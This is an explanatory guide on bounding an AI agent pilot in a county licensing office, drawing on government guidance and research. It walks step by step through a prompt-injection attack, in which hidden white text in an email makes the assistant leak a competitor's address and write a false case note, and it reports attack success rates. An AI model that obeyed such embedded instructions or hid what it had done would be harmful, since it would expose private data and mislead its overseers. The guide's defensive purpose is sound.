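# Setting the limits of one AI workflow in a public agency before a pilot: allowed, denied and approval-required actions

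## What it means to bound an AI workflow

Bounding an AI workflow means setting written limits before an AI system starts on one defined piece of an office's work. The limits cover which actions the system may take alone, which need a person's approval, which it may never take, and when the whole workflow must stop. Most government guidance on such limits dates from late 2025 and 2026, and responds to AI systems that can send letters or change records as well as write drafts.

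A workflow here means the steps an office follows to handle one kind of business, such as renewing a licence or answering a request for records. Agencies usually try an AI system in a pilot, a trial on real cases with a limit on its scale and length, before they decide on regular use. Mistakes in a pilot affect real people, such as an applicant who gets a wrong letter, so the agency has to set limits on what the system may do before the pilot begins.

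### Drafting and acting

Generative AI, the kind most office workers used first, produces text on request. Someone asks for a letter, reads it, and sends it or throws it away. A bad draft does little harm as long as somebody reads it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises federal departments, distinguishes "agentic" AI as AI that carries out steps in other systems in pursuit of a goal. The guide illustrates the difference with the example of scheduling a meeting at four levels.

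- Level 1, assistive: the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
- Level 2, semi-autonomous: the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation, which a person then approves.
- Level 3, high autonomy: a person gives a general instruction to set up a meeting with three named colleagues next week. The system books it using permissions the person has delegated, logs what it did and notifies the person.
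- Level 4, adaptive autonomy: the system monitors changes in people's availability, proposes or carries out rescheduling within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person.

For a public agency, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most. Up to level 2, a person must approve anything before it reaches someone else. At level 3, the workflow sends the invitation to three people before anyone has checked it. A mistake there hardly matters because someone can move the meeting. In a licensing office, the same step could send one applicant's address to another, which can't be undone.

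Keeping a system at the drafting stage can also be hard. In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, an agent drafts replies to service requests and routes them to staff. Its designers meant it only to draft, but some reply and routing actions in their ticketing system automatically mark a request as closed. During a surge in demand, the agent began to trigger closures. Some clients got incomplete service, and staff had to reopen the cases. Nobody had decided to let the agent close cases, but it could do so through the reply and routing actions. Whether a system "only drafts" therefore depends as much on the software around it as on the AI.

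### Agents and tools

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents have no agreed definition. A workable definition for an office is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act in other systems as well as write text. A tool is an outside function the agent can call, such as one that looks up a database record, sends an email or updates a case system.

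A language model produces only text. When it has tools, some of that text is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a licence number. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and either runs the tool or refuses. It then returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

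Everything the agent does to the outside world passes through that surrounding software, which makes a boundary possible. If the agency connects four tools, the agent can do four kinds of thing. The exception is what IMDA calls a computer use agent, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. It can click, scroll and type to reach anything a member of staff could reach from the same screen, so an official can learn almost nothing about what it might do from a list of its tools.

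Agents also differ from the automation that many offices already run. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies of the Australian state of New South Wales, gives invoice routing by fixed rules as an example of traditional automation. It reserves agents for work that branches or changes, where the system has to choose the next step. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, likewise classes any fully scripted workflow as automation. An official can read a script to see everything it will do, but an agent puts its steps together case by case, so the limits have to apply to the actions available to it.

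### Action space and autonomy

How dangerous an agent is depends on more than its autonomy. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from the action space, which is the range of actions the agent can take and depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

The action space depends mostly on which systems the agent can reach (a sealed test environment, the agency's internal systems, or services outside the agency) and whether it can write to them or only read from them. Autonomy depends on how tightly the instructions prescribe the work, from a detailed standard procedure to "use your own judgment", and on the human role. IMDA's range of human roles runs from reviewing every action the agent proposes to letting it work without approval and possibly auditing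 it afterwards.

Autonomy and the size of the action space can move in opposite directions, as IMDA shows with two versions of a software engineering agent. The first may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change files or reach external systems, so it has considerable autonomy in a small action space. The second may browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has little autonomy in a large action space. The two versions would be hard to rank on a single scale, and they fail differently. The first can reach a wrong diagnosis or read something it didn't need to, while the second can do real damage if its approver stops paying attention.

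In the meeting example, moving from level 2 to level 3 adds little to what the system can do, but a person no longer steps in between drafting an invitation and sending it. Moving from level 3 to level 4 requires almost no new tools, because the system can already read calendars and send invitations, but it gives the system more freedom to choose when to act. The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* accordingly requires agencies to document both an autonomy level, on a scale from 0 to 5, and an approved action space for each agent.

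An official with little time should probably settle the action space first. It consists largely of permissions, which a colleague can check by trying them. Autonomy depends partly on plain-language instructions, which a model can misread. IMDA advises organisations to block a tool through access controls where possible, rather than tell the agent in its prompt not to use it.

### Three lists and a stop boundary

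The boundary document records these choices, and its core is three lists. The agent may take an allowed action without asking anyone at the time. It may prepare an approval-required action, but the action runs only after a named person approves that instance. It may never take a denied action, whoever asks for it. Digital NSW advises agent owners to set limits in almost the same three parts (actions open to the agent, actions that wait for a person's approval, and work reserved for people) and to prevent agents from changing them. The document also sets a stop boundary, which defines in advance the conditions under which the agent halts, the agency suspends the workflow or the pilot ends. This covers cases where the workflow as a whole has gone wrong, even if each action was on the right list.

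### Two older practices behind the lists

The lists and the reasoning behind them combine older practices from computer security and public administration rather than starting with AI, and each field supplies something the other lacks.

Computer security has used two rules about access since the 1970s. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Deny by default means refusing anything not listed as permitted. Oklahoma requires its agencies to follow both, but deny by default only "where technically feasible". Least privilege is also central to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted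 access.

They also recommend deny lists and explicit "do-not-do" rules. A deny list is a weak control on its own, because it allows anything its writer didn't think of. When the software already refuses unlisted actions by default, a deny list identifies the ones the agency has considered and ruled out, which no supervisor can approve. Other unlisted actions are ones the agency has not considered or not yet needed, and it may add them after a review.

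Access control can still fail when an agent has rights that the person instructing it lacks, as in one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover deleting the logs and nothing checks whether the insider belongs to the IT group entitled to order the deletion. Security specialists call it a confused deputy when someone with few rights uses the rights of a more powerful program. Narrower permissions would have helped, but an agent that serves many people will often have some right that some of them lack.

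Written delegation of authority addresses that problem. A minister or agency head cannot sign everything, so a delegation instrument records which office holder may exercise which powers, often up to a sum of money, and which decisions stay with the minister or head. The World Economic Forum notes that "agent" has long referred to people, including public sector agents, who act for an organisation within set bounds, and it models its authorization record on that idea. IMDA applies the central rule of delegation, that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Its rule of thumb is that a user cannot give an agent permissions the user lacks, which would have stopped the deletion in the firewall case. IMDA also calls for the organisation to keep a clear record of each delegation.

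Oklahoma's standard reads most like a formal delegation of authority. An authorised state employee approves what it calls an "action authority envelope", which sets the agent's autonomy level, permitted types of action, thresholds, systems, data access and the conditions for passing a case to a person. The employee signs the envelope but does not have to sign off on each action within it, just as an agency head who signs a delegation does not sign every letter sent under it. Ten kinds of action, including licensing decisions and outside communications, still need human approval.

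An AI agent can't be held to blame as a human delegate can. Officials who abuse a delegation can lose their jobs, and that prospect shapes how they behave. The World Economic Forum, which compares agents to human delegates, concedes that agents have no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. People therefore remain responsible for the work they delegate to an agent. The Government of Canada holds a designated human owner accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions. Employees who break Oklahoma's standard face discipline, up to dismissal.

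### Who has issued what, and with what force

Much of this guidance uses similar vocabulary, and advice is easy to mistake for law. Oklahoma's standard is the clearest example of binding rules. It is based on state statute, took effect on 30 July 2026 and applies to every agent that a state agency develops, buys, pilots or uses.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the federal government on digital policy, announced new material on agents on 4 June. Its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is labelled "best practice guidance", and agencies are expected to apply it. Some of its criteria, such as assigning a human to answer for an agent's decisions, appear under the heading "Agencies must". Under the parent standard, an agency has to satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, but the Digital Transformation Agency intends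 the standard as guidance for pilots and early experiments. For an Australian pilot, "must" is therefore best read as advance notice of what will be required in regular use.

Singapore released its framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The updated version, 1.5, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA revised it again on 5 June. For American state and local offices, *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), from the think tank Urban Institute, includes separate practical guides for agents that interact with staff and agents that interact with the public.

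| Issuer | Date | Written for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital NSW | October 2025 | New South Wales agencies | Advisory; "not mandatory" |
| IMDA | January 2026; version 1.5 in May, updated in June | Any organisation deploying agents | Voluntary |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advisory |
| World Economic Forum | May 2026 | Teams piloting or deploying agents | Not official |
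| Government of Canada | 22 May 2026 | Federal departments | Advisory |
| Digital Transformation Agency | 4 June 2026 | Australian federal agencies | Best-practice guidance with "must" criteria; guidance only for pilots |
| State of Oklahoma | 30 July 2026 | Oklahoma state agencies | Binding |
| Cressman | 19 August 2026 | US state and local agencies | Not official |

Governments are still publishing guidance on AI agents. The Gouvernement du Québec (2026) has issued a guide to agentic AI in French. On 20 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency began offering agents on Gennai, the AI platform for about 180,000 government staff, and published safety rules called the Gennai standard, according to *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026). It is unclear whether those rules legally bind ministries. Staff can build and run their own agents on the platform, so shared limits will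 probably matter more there than a separate document for each agent.

For most agencies, and for nearly any county or city office, all of this is advice. They can choose their own lists and thresholds, but the law that already governs their work still applies. Digital NSW attaches a page of privacy, records and discrimination statutes to its optional guideline. The Government of Canada tells departments to check whether its separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies before they use an agent.

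## Choosing the workflow and naming its users

An office should decide whether a task needs an agent before deciding what the agent may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies ask organisations to consider every remedy for a repetitive task, including reducing or dropping it. If many emails in an inbox come from people who can't understand a renewal notice, a clearer notice may help more than any software.

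In this invented example, a county office that renews licences wants to pilot an AI assistant on the email about one licence type for eight weeks (40 working days). Sixty of these emails arrive each working day, so the pilot will cover 2,400. The assistant can read email, look up licence records, route cases to staff, draft and send replies, and propose fee refunds. It could also cancel a licence, which nobody in the office wants, because the account it uses to route cases can also change a licence's status.

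### Whether the work needs an agent

Digital NSW lists ten features that favour an agent, and suggests simpler automation or a chatbot where few of them apply. Six apply to the county's inbox. The emails are free text, and answering one takes several steps that each depend on the last. The steps vary with what the applicant wrote, and the assistant may have to ask for a missing document. The work is frequent, and the office can measure success, for instance by counting the days to a correct reply. Three features don't apply, because the work doesn't need live data feeds, a search through more material than a person could review, or a team of specialists. The tenth, a process that runs within clear limits with little human involvement, doesn't apply yet because the office hasn't set the limits.

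Six out of ten is a reasonable case for using an agent, though Digital NSW sets no pass mark and the score measures only how useful an agent would be. A workflow earns ticks for unpredictable paths and for running with little human involvement, both of which make an agent harder to control, so even a workflow that scores ten can be a bad place to start.

Under a shorter test proposed by the World Economic Forum, an agent suits work where the office can describe success and the constraints on it without specifying every step. The county's inbox holds two kinds of work. When someone asks whether a renewal form has arrived, a script can find the record, read the date and fill in a template. When an applicant attaches last year's form, disputes a late fee and mentions a new address in one message, the office needs a system that can choose its next step. If nearly all the email is of the first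 kind, the office should buy the script.

The office can find out by reading a few hundred past emails before it commits any money. This also gives it a baseline for the pilot. Digital NSW advises agencies to record current processing times, error rates and customer satisfaction beforehand, and the World Economic Forum recommends agreed examples of good work, so that technical staff and supervisors judge the agent by the same standard. The Government of Canada also suggests asking whether another part of government already has a similar agent to use or copy, which could spare the office the whole effort.

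### One purpose

The office then writes down a single purpose for the workflow. The "must" criteria in the Australian Government's addendum on agents require agencies to identify the tasks, goals and success criteria, break large goals into smaller tasks, and narrow each agent's scope to reduce errors.

For the county, the purpose might read: "Answer email about renewing this licence from the licence record and the published rules, and pass anything that needs a decision to an officer." This excludes new applications, complaints, enforcement and other licence types. "Help staff with licensing correspondence" would cover almost anything, though it would be easier to agree on.

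A narrow purpose matters most a few weeks into a pilot, when someone notices that the assistant already has access to the records and asks it to chase unpaid fines. Under the State of Oklahoma's binding standard, approval covers only the documented purpose, and any material change needs a new review before it takes effect. An office without such a rule can do the same, but only if the purpose is specific enough for a reader to tell when a request falls outside it.

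### Mapping the steps and what happens after them

The next step is to map the work as staff do it now. The map should come from the clerk who handles the inbox, since a manual may leave out shortcuts and exceptions. In the county, the clerk opens an email, works out who sent it and which licence it concerns, checks the record, decides whether it is a renewal matter, then answers it or passes it on and notes the result in the case file. The Australian Government requires a record of the order of the tasks and their dependencies, and recommends listing every tool and resource the agent will use.

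The list of operations should start from the permissions on the accounts the agent will use, because the pilot plan covers only what people want the agent to do. The county's plan doesn't mention cancelling a licence, for example, but the case-system account has permission to do it.

Even a full list of the agent's operations leaves out what the connected system does next. In the Government of Canada's ticketing case, the system's own rules closed the requests, so an official who mapped only the agent's steps would have found nothing wrong.

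The Canadian guide also gives a second version of the case, with safeguards. The agent runs in a "draft only" mode and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. Any attempt to close a ticket pauses the agent and alerts the team, and staff have a tested way to reopen tickets. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers closures, and staff catch and reverse them. The agent was not supposed to be able to change a ticket's status, so most likely the restriction covered its permissions but left the ticketing system's own rule running. A better map would have led the team to switch that rule off before launch.

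The county's list might look like the one below. The office and the side effects are invented, but an official could check a real system for each side effect.

| Operation | What the office wants from it | What the connected system may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email | The assistant has the text | Mark the message as read, so a clerk assumes a colleague has it |
| Look up a licence record | The expiry date and any missing documents | Return the whole record, with home address and payment history |
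| Route a case | The right officer receives it | Restart the deadline for an answer |
| Draft a reply | A clerk can see a proposed answer | Save the draft to the case file, where it may count as a public record |
| Send a reply | The applicant has an answer | Close the case |
| Propose a refund | A finance officer sees the proposal | Mark the fee as unpaid, which blocks the renewal |
| Cancel a licence | Nothing | Remove the holder from the public register and send a notice |

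Before the office sorts the operations into allowed, approval-required and denied, it needs to know whether sending a reply closes the case. If it does, the office has to change that rule or treat the two as one operation.

An office can't rely on the agent to notice such effects. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for handling tickets and requests. It contained more than 4,000 business rules, which are small programs that run when a record changes, and 55 larger workflows. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee whose clearance is high enough for it. A hidden workflow then lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another takes away equipment that the lower clearance no longer covers. The agent sees only that each assignment succeeded. A single action can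 have many such effects. A sample log in the paper lists 88 database changes across four tables.

The researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 50 tasks, averaging 13 steps each. When the models saw only the responses from their tools, they completed 2% to 8% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. When they also saw the resulting database changes, they completed 14% to 30%. Newer models would probably do better, and most renewal emails are simpler than these tasks, so the county shouldn't expect such high failure rates. The comparison is still useful because the models did better on the same tasks once they could see what their actions had changed.

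Written rules also help models predict what an action will change. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, asked models to predict which database fields an action would change, and to what values. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of distinct changes that the model predicted or the system made. If a model predicts four changes and the system makes four, but only two match, the score is 2 out of 6, or 33 on a scale of 100. Four leading models scored about 10 without the system's business rules and about 40 with them.

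An office should therefore ask its case system's administrator for those rules and add them to the map. It still shouldn't rely on a model, or on a person reading the rules, to predict every outcome. A score of 40 leaves a lot of room for error, and Nair and colleagues point out that some outcomes depend on the order in which the rules run, which the written configuration doesn't fully show. They established the correct answers by running each action in an isolated copy of the system and reading the audit log. A county with a test copy of its case system can do the same for seven operations in an afternoon or two. It should date the results because administrators keep changing the rules.

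Researchers were still working on hidden side effects in October 2026. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put a software check in front of every action and had another agent work out the hidden rules by experiment. This raised safe completion on the *World of Workflows* tasks by 5 to 15 percentage points over the best competing method. They warn that even a correctly written check can pass an unsafe action when its information about the records is out of date. If the county's software checks each refund against the fee status, it can wrongly approve a refund when an earlier step has changed that status without the software detecting it.

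### Who may instruct the agent

"User" is an imprecise term for the people who deal with an agent. In the county, the renewal clerks and their supervisor may give the assistant instructions. The assistant handles cases for applicants for the one licence type, who write to it all day but may not instruct it.

The assistant also affects people who don't use it. Officers on other desks receive the cases it routes. A business partner may appear on an applicant's record. People who renew by post may wait longer if clerks spend their mornings on the assistant's queue. The World Economic Forum advises teams to record the affected stakeholders along with the users, and to specify which languages the agent will work in. If some applicants write in Spanish, the county has to decide whether the assistant answers them or passes them to a person. Digital NSW also wants agencies to tell people when they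 are dealing with an agent, and Oklahoma forbids agents from presenting themselves as human users.

A list of permitted users doesn't define what each user may ask for. The insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's firewall scenario could instruct the agent but had no right to order the deletion. The agent became a confused deputy because nothing checked whether the insider had that right.

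This can happen without malice. A county clerk who has no power to cancel licences might write, "This shop has shut, please close it out," meaning the email thread. The assistant takes it to mean the licence, and its account has permission to cancel licences.

The records can then mislead investigators. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record every action under a trusted agent's name.

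Oklahoma prohibits its agencies from using an employee's credentials in place of an approved identity for an AI agent, and it requires each agent to be distinguishable in the logs. Sharing the clerk's login would limit the assistant to what the clerk can do, but an auditor couldn't tell the clerk's actions from the assistant's.

It is better to give the agent its own account and limit each request to actions that both the agent and the person asking are allowed to take. The World Economic Forum states this rule for agents that call other agents, but it also works when a person makes the request. Suppose the agent can look up records, send replies and cancel licences, while the clerk can look up records, send replies and waive late fees. The agent can then only look up records and send replies for the clerk. The agent's log should also name the person behind each request, as Oklahoma requires.

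Applicants need a stricter rule, because the assistant has to read whatever they send. Prompt injection is text hidden in material the agent reads that tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it may never be fully cured. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop it by making the database treat form entries strictly as data. A language model, which David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy", has no such separation. It receives the office's instructions and the applicant's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so a recruitment system may follow a hidden line in a CV instructing it to approve the candidate.

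He recommends a rule from an online discussion between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the county's assistant works on an applicant's email, it should be able to do only what the office would let that applicant do. An applicant may ask for a refund or the status of a renewal, but may not see a neighbour's record or cancel a competitor's licence. A sender's address is also weak proof of who wrote the message, so the office may have to allow the assistant even less.

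David C suggests that the work may not suit a language model if an office can't tolerate the remaining risk. An inbox open to anyone is a harder place to start than a queue only staff can add to.

### How sensitive a first workflow may be

Official guidance differs on how much risk is acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. Existing evaluations capture only part of real working conditions, and small changes in wording can change their results. An agent may also behave differently when tested. Failures spread because each component acts on what the others pass to it, and an attacker who takes over an agent gains all of its access. The six agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until testing and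 security practice mature.

The Government of Canada is less restrictive. It warns that agents bring extra risks to fairness and legal compliance in grants, procurement, regulation and decisions about people's rights, but it doesn't rule out using them there. One of its examples is an agent that checks incoming applications against eligibility rules and passes borderline files to a person. It argues that agents help most with work that is repetitive, slow and easy to verify, with a public servant still making the final decision. It also argues that small, well-bounded pilots let an agency add permissions as it gains experience.

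Oklahoma makes a similar position binding on its state agencies. An AI agent may prepare decisions on licences, but a person must approve each one. The standard cites possible gains in efficiency and service as the reason for using agents, and it holds the agency responsible for everything its agents do.

In practice the positions differ less than they seem to. Canada also tells departments to try decision support and low-risk internal work first, and the World Economic Forum recommends first uses where errors have small consequences and can be reversed. The joint guidance calls for human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which suggests that agents will sometimes be in a position to take such actions. The remaining dispute is whether an agency may move on to higher-stakes work now and rely on human approval to keep it safe.

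That depends partly on whether people check what they approve. The Government of Canada itself warns that staff under pressure can start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. If that happens often, the main argument for higher-stakes work fails, and the joint guidance is right.

Approval also doesn't limit what the assistant reads. By the time a clerk sees a proposed reply, the assistant has already read the applicant's record, and some of it may be in the draft. The joint guidance's "non-sensitive" condition addresses this directly, while Canada and Oklahoma use separate rules on data access. For a first pilot, the joint guidance is the safer default on data, even in an office that trusts its approvers.

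The county's pilot doesn't meet that default. Renewal emails contain names, home addresses and payment details, the replies go to the public, and a wrongly cancelled licence could close someone's business. An office that followed the joint guidance strictly would start with something smaller, such as an assistant that answers clerks' questions about the published renewal rules and never sees an applicant's record. The invented county goes ahead on the Canadian and Oklahoman terms, with officials deciding anything that affects a licence. None of these documents binds the county, so it should record its choice and reasons in the boundary document. It should also give the assistant access to as little personal data as possible.

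## Limiting the data the system can read, keep and send

An AI agent needs separate limits on what data it may read, what it may change, what it may remember or log, and where it may send data, because a limit on one does little to restrict the others. For example, an agent that can't change records can still email them to a stranger.

It is safest to start with read-only access to one record at a time, with no memory kept between cases and no data sent outside the office. An office should allow more only where a task within the workflow's written purpose would otherwise fail. The Government of Canada also advises asking what harm any access could cause before granting it.

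### Reading and changing

The county's lookup returns the whole licence record, but most replies need only the expiry date, any missing documents and the current fee. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent checking whether one employee is on a guest list. The agent could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that employee only. The county can similarly limit what its system reads if its case-system administrator builds a lookup that returns only the three fields most replies need.

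Limiting the assistant to one record at a time does little to protect the register if the assistant chooses the record, because it could read them all in turn. Ordinary software should match the sender's address to a licence and open only that record while the assistant handles the email. If nothing matches, a clerk can look for the right record. Some work needs more than one record, such as a question from a business with several licences, and the office could then open all the records with that owner.

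The Canadian guide recommends "read-only by default", which still lets an agent draft. The office adds the power to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. The county should therefore ask for permission only to route cases, not to change a licence's status. A change that staff can easily undo, such as moving a case to another queue, may justify that much write access.

### Memory, logs and destinations

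The Australian Government distinguishes three ways an agent can hold information. State lasts for one task, short-term memory lasts for a session, and long-term memory carries over between sessions. The county's assistant doesn't need long-term memory, because it can reread the email thread if an applicant writes again next week.

AEPD describes two risks of long-term memory. A customer service agent that stores past complaints to improve its answers may reveal one customer's details to another who words a message cleverly. A malicious instruction can also stay in memory after the case that introduced it has closed. The State of Oklahoma requires agencies to separate memory by agent and by use case, and to set rules for keeping and purging it. But all the county's renewal emails belong to one use case, so that minimum would still allow details to pass between applicants. AEPD suggests also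 separating memory by case, or switching off persistent memory. Telling the agent in a prompt to disregard what it has stored is not the same as switching memory off. If the assistant keeps misexplaining a rule, staff can correct its instructions without storing anything about an applicant.

The office still needs a log of what the assistant did, but a log that copied every email in full would amount to a second file on each applicant. Canada advises recording the tool used, the time, the outcome and the type of value passed to the tool. It advises recording the actual values only where oversight, security or program integrity requires them.

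Data can leave the office by routes other than email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can pass information to an outsider by loading an image or offering a link. If a supplier hosts the AI model, it also receives every email and record that the assistant reads. AEPD treats such a supplier as a processor of personal data on the office's behalf, so the office should check how long the supplier keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. Unless the county runs its own model, the "no outside destination" rule needs one written exception, for the supplier.

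### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose the county had set none of these limits, and the assistant could look up any licence and send its own replies. A prompt injection might then run as follows.

1. Someone emails to ask whether a renewal form has arrived. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, a second paragraph tells the assistant to look up a competitor's licence and include the owner's home address in its answer.
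2. The software passes the whole message to the model along with the office's instructions. The colour of the letters is lost, so the model receives both paragraphs as ordinary text.
3. The model produces a request to look up the competitor's licence.
4. The software runs the lookup, because the assistant's account may read any record.
5. The home address comes back as text, and the model writes it into the reply.
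6. The reply goes to the sender, while the assistant's note in the case file reads "Confirmed receipt of renewal form".

The attack involves no stolen password or exploited faulty program. Whether it is stopped at step 3 depends on the model. Restricting the lookup to the sender's own licence would stop it at step 4, and a clerk who read the reply could stop it at step 6.

The misleading note is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack normally counted only if it did harm and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing message contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, and the user gets a summary that looks complete.

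In the second case study in Canada's guide, an agent that monitors documents follows instructions embedded in something it reads, and sensitive information gets out. In the version with safeguards, the team tests the agent beforehand with prompts designed to mislead it, and tells it to ignore any instructions it finds in documents. The agent has read-only access to approved sources, and software removes links, scripts and macros so that it reads only plain text. It can add a tag, create an alert or route a document for review, but sharing outside the department is off by default. If it behaves oddly, staff pause it and review the run before anything leaves the department.

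Telling the model to ignore embedded instructions works only if it does so. Most of the other safeguards limit the damage even when the model follows one. The county can copy nearly all of them, though it can't restrict an open inbox to approved sources. Converting messages to plain text would let a clerk see the white paragraph, but the assistant would still read it.

### How often attacks succeed

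In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would probably succeed less often on a single try, but they can try repeatedly. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

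Newer models resist familiar attacks better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) that attacks from that competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Attacks that are revised after they fail succeed much more often. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. When attackers could revise their text over up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant.

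The two most resistant agents were much harder to push into changing something than into giving a corrupted answer. For the best of them, the rates were 8% for changes and 41% for corrupted answers. This is only partly reassuring for a licensing office, where a corrupted answer may go out as an official letter.

Kurakin and colleagues had sixteen AI agents share notes and make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to get a model to call a tool unrelated to its task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the attacks in 66 scenarios, while none of the other six models did so in more than 10. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and the attackers could see the result of each attempt, which a stranger writing to the county usually couldn't. When attackers couldn't read Argon's reasoning, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios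 against attackers built on Argon itself, and in more than 96% against attackers built on weaker models. A county therefore faces less risk from an ordinary fraudster than the main results suggest, though the risk rises if the fraudster gets a better model.

An attacker may not need hidden text. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested email agents on messages that used only persuasion, such as a supposed colleague on a shared project asking for an access token. Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections. On newly written messages shaped by agents' earlier responses, four of nine other agents caught fewer than 10% and went along with more than 45%. The test scored the agents' chosen actions and drafts without sending anything. In the county's case, a filter for hidden instructions would let through a polite note from "the applicant's accountant" asking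 for a payment history.

Defences that try to make the model refuse have a poor record against determined attackers. Kurakin and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues got past twelve popular defences in 2025, raising the attackers' success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. Checks outside the model look better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application, 19% in banking and never in an office workspace. With it, the average across the three was 4.2%, and 2.6% under an attack designed to get around it. The evaluation tested only one such attack, written by hand, and describes the contrast with other defences as "suggestive, not conclusive".

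An office should therefore assume that a hostile email will sometimes control its assistant, and decide what the assistant could do in that state.

### Three things to keep apart

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make it fetch private data and send it to them. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because the other 5% still get through, and advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining all three.

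Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things, so it would also cover an email that tricked the county's assistant into cancelling a licence.

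In one example, Meta describes three ways an email assistant could meet the rule, and each would give the county a different system.

- The assistant reads email only from trusted senders. This rules out a public inbox.
- The assistant has no private data. It can explain how to renew and what it costs, and send the answer itself, but it can't say whether a form has arrived.
- The assistant reads email and records, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. Meta also allows replies to trusted recipients without approval.

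An assistant can therefore meet the rule unless it reads the public's email, consults records and also answers on its own. AEPD applies the same rule to an automatic email responder with unrestricted access to sensitive information, and concludes that this configuration "should not be allowed".

It is worth letting the county's assistant see only the sender's own record and reply only to the address on that record. A hidden instruction could then reveal nothing that the recipient wasn't entitled to know. But a clerk should still approve replies, because an outsider could forge a licence holder's address and cause the county to email that person false payment instructions.

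The office can vary the arrangement from email to email. Meta allows an agent to switch configurations within a session if the change blocks the attack. The assistant could start each email able to reply without approval but with no access to records. Once it opened a record, it would need approval to reply from then on. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) writes a similar rule as a ban on combining permissions. If an agent would receive both database access and external email, software removes the email permission.

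Splitting the work between several agents doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026; seL4 is a secure operating-system kernel) gives the example of one agent that reads untrusted email, another that reads private records and a third that can make payments. If the first two pass text to the third, the agents together have all three properties. The paper's solution is to pass on only parsed fields, so that no model reads anything else the sender wrote.

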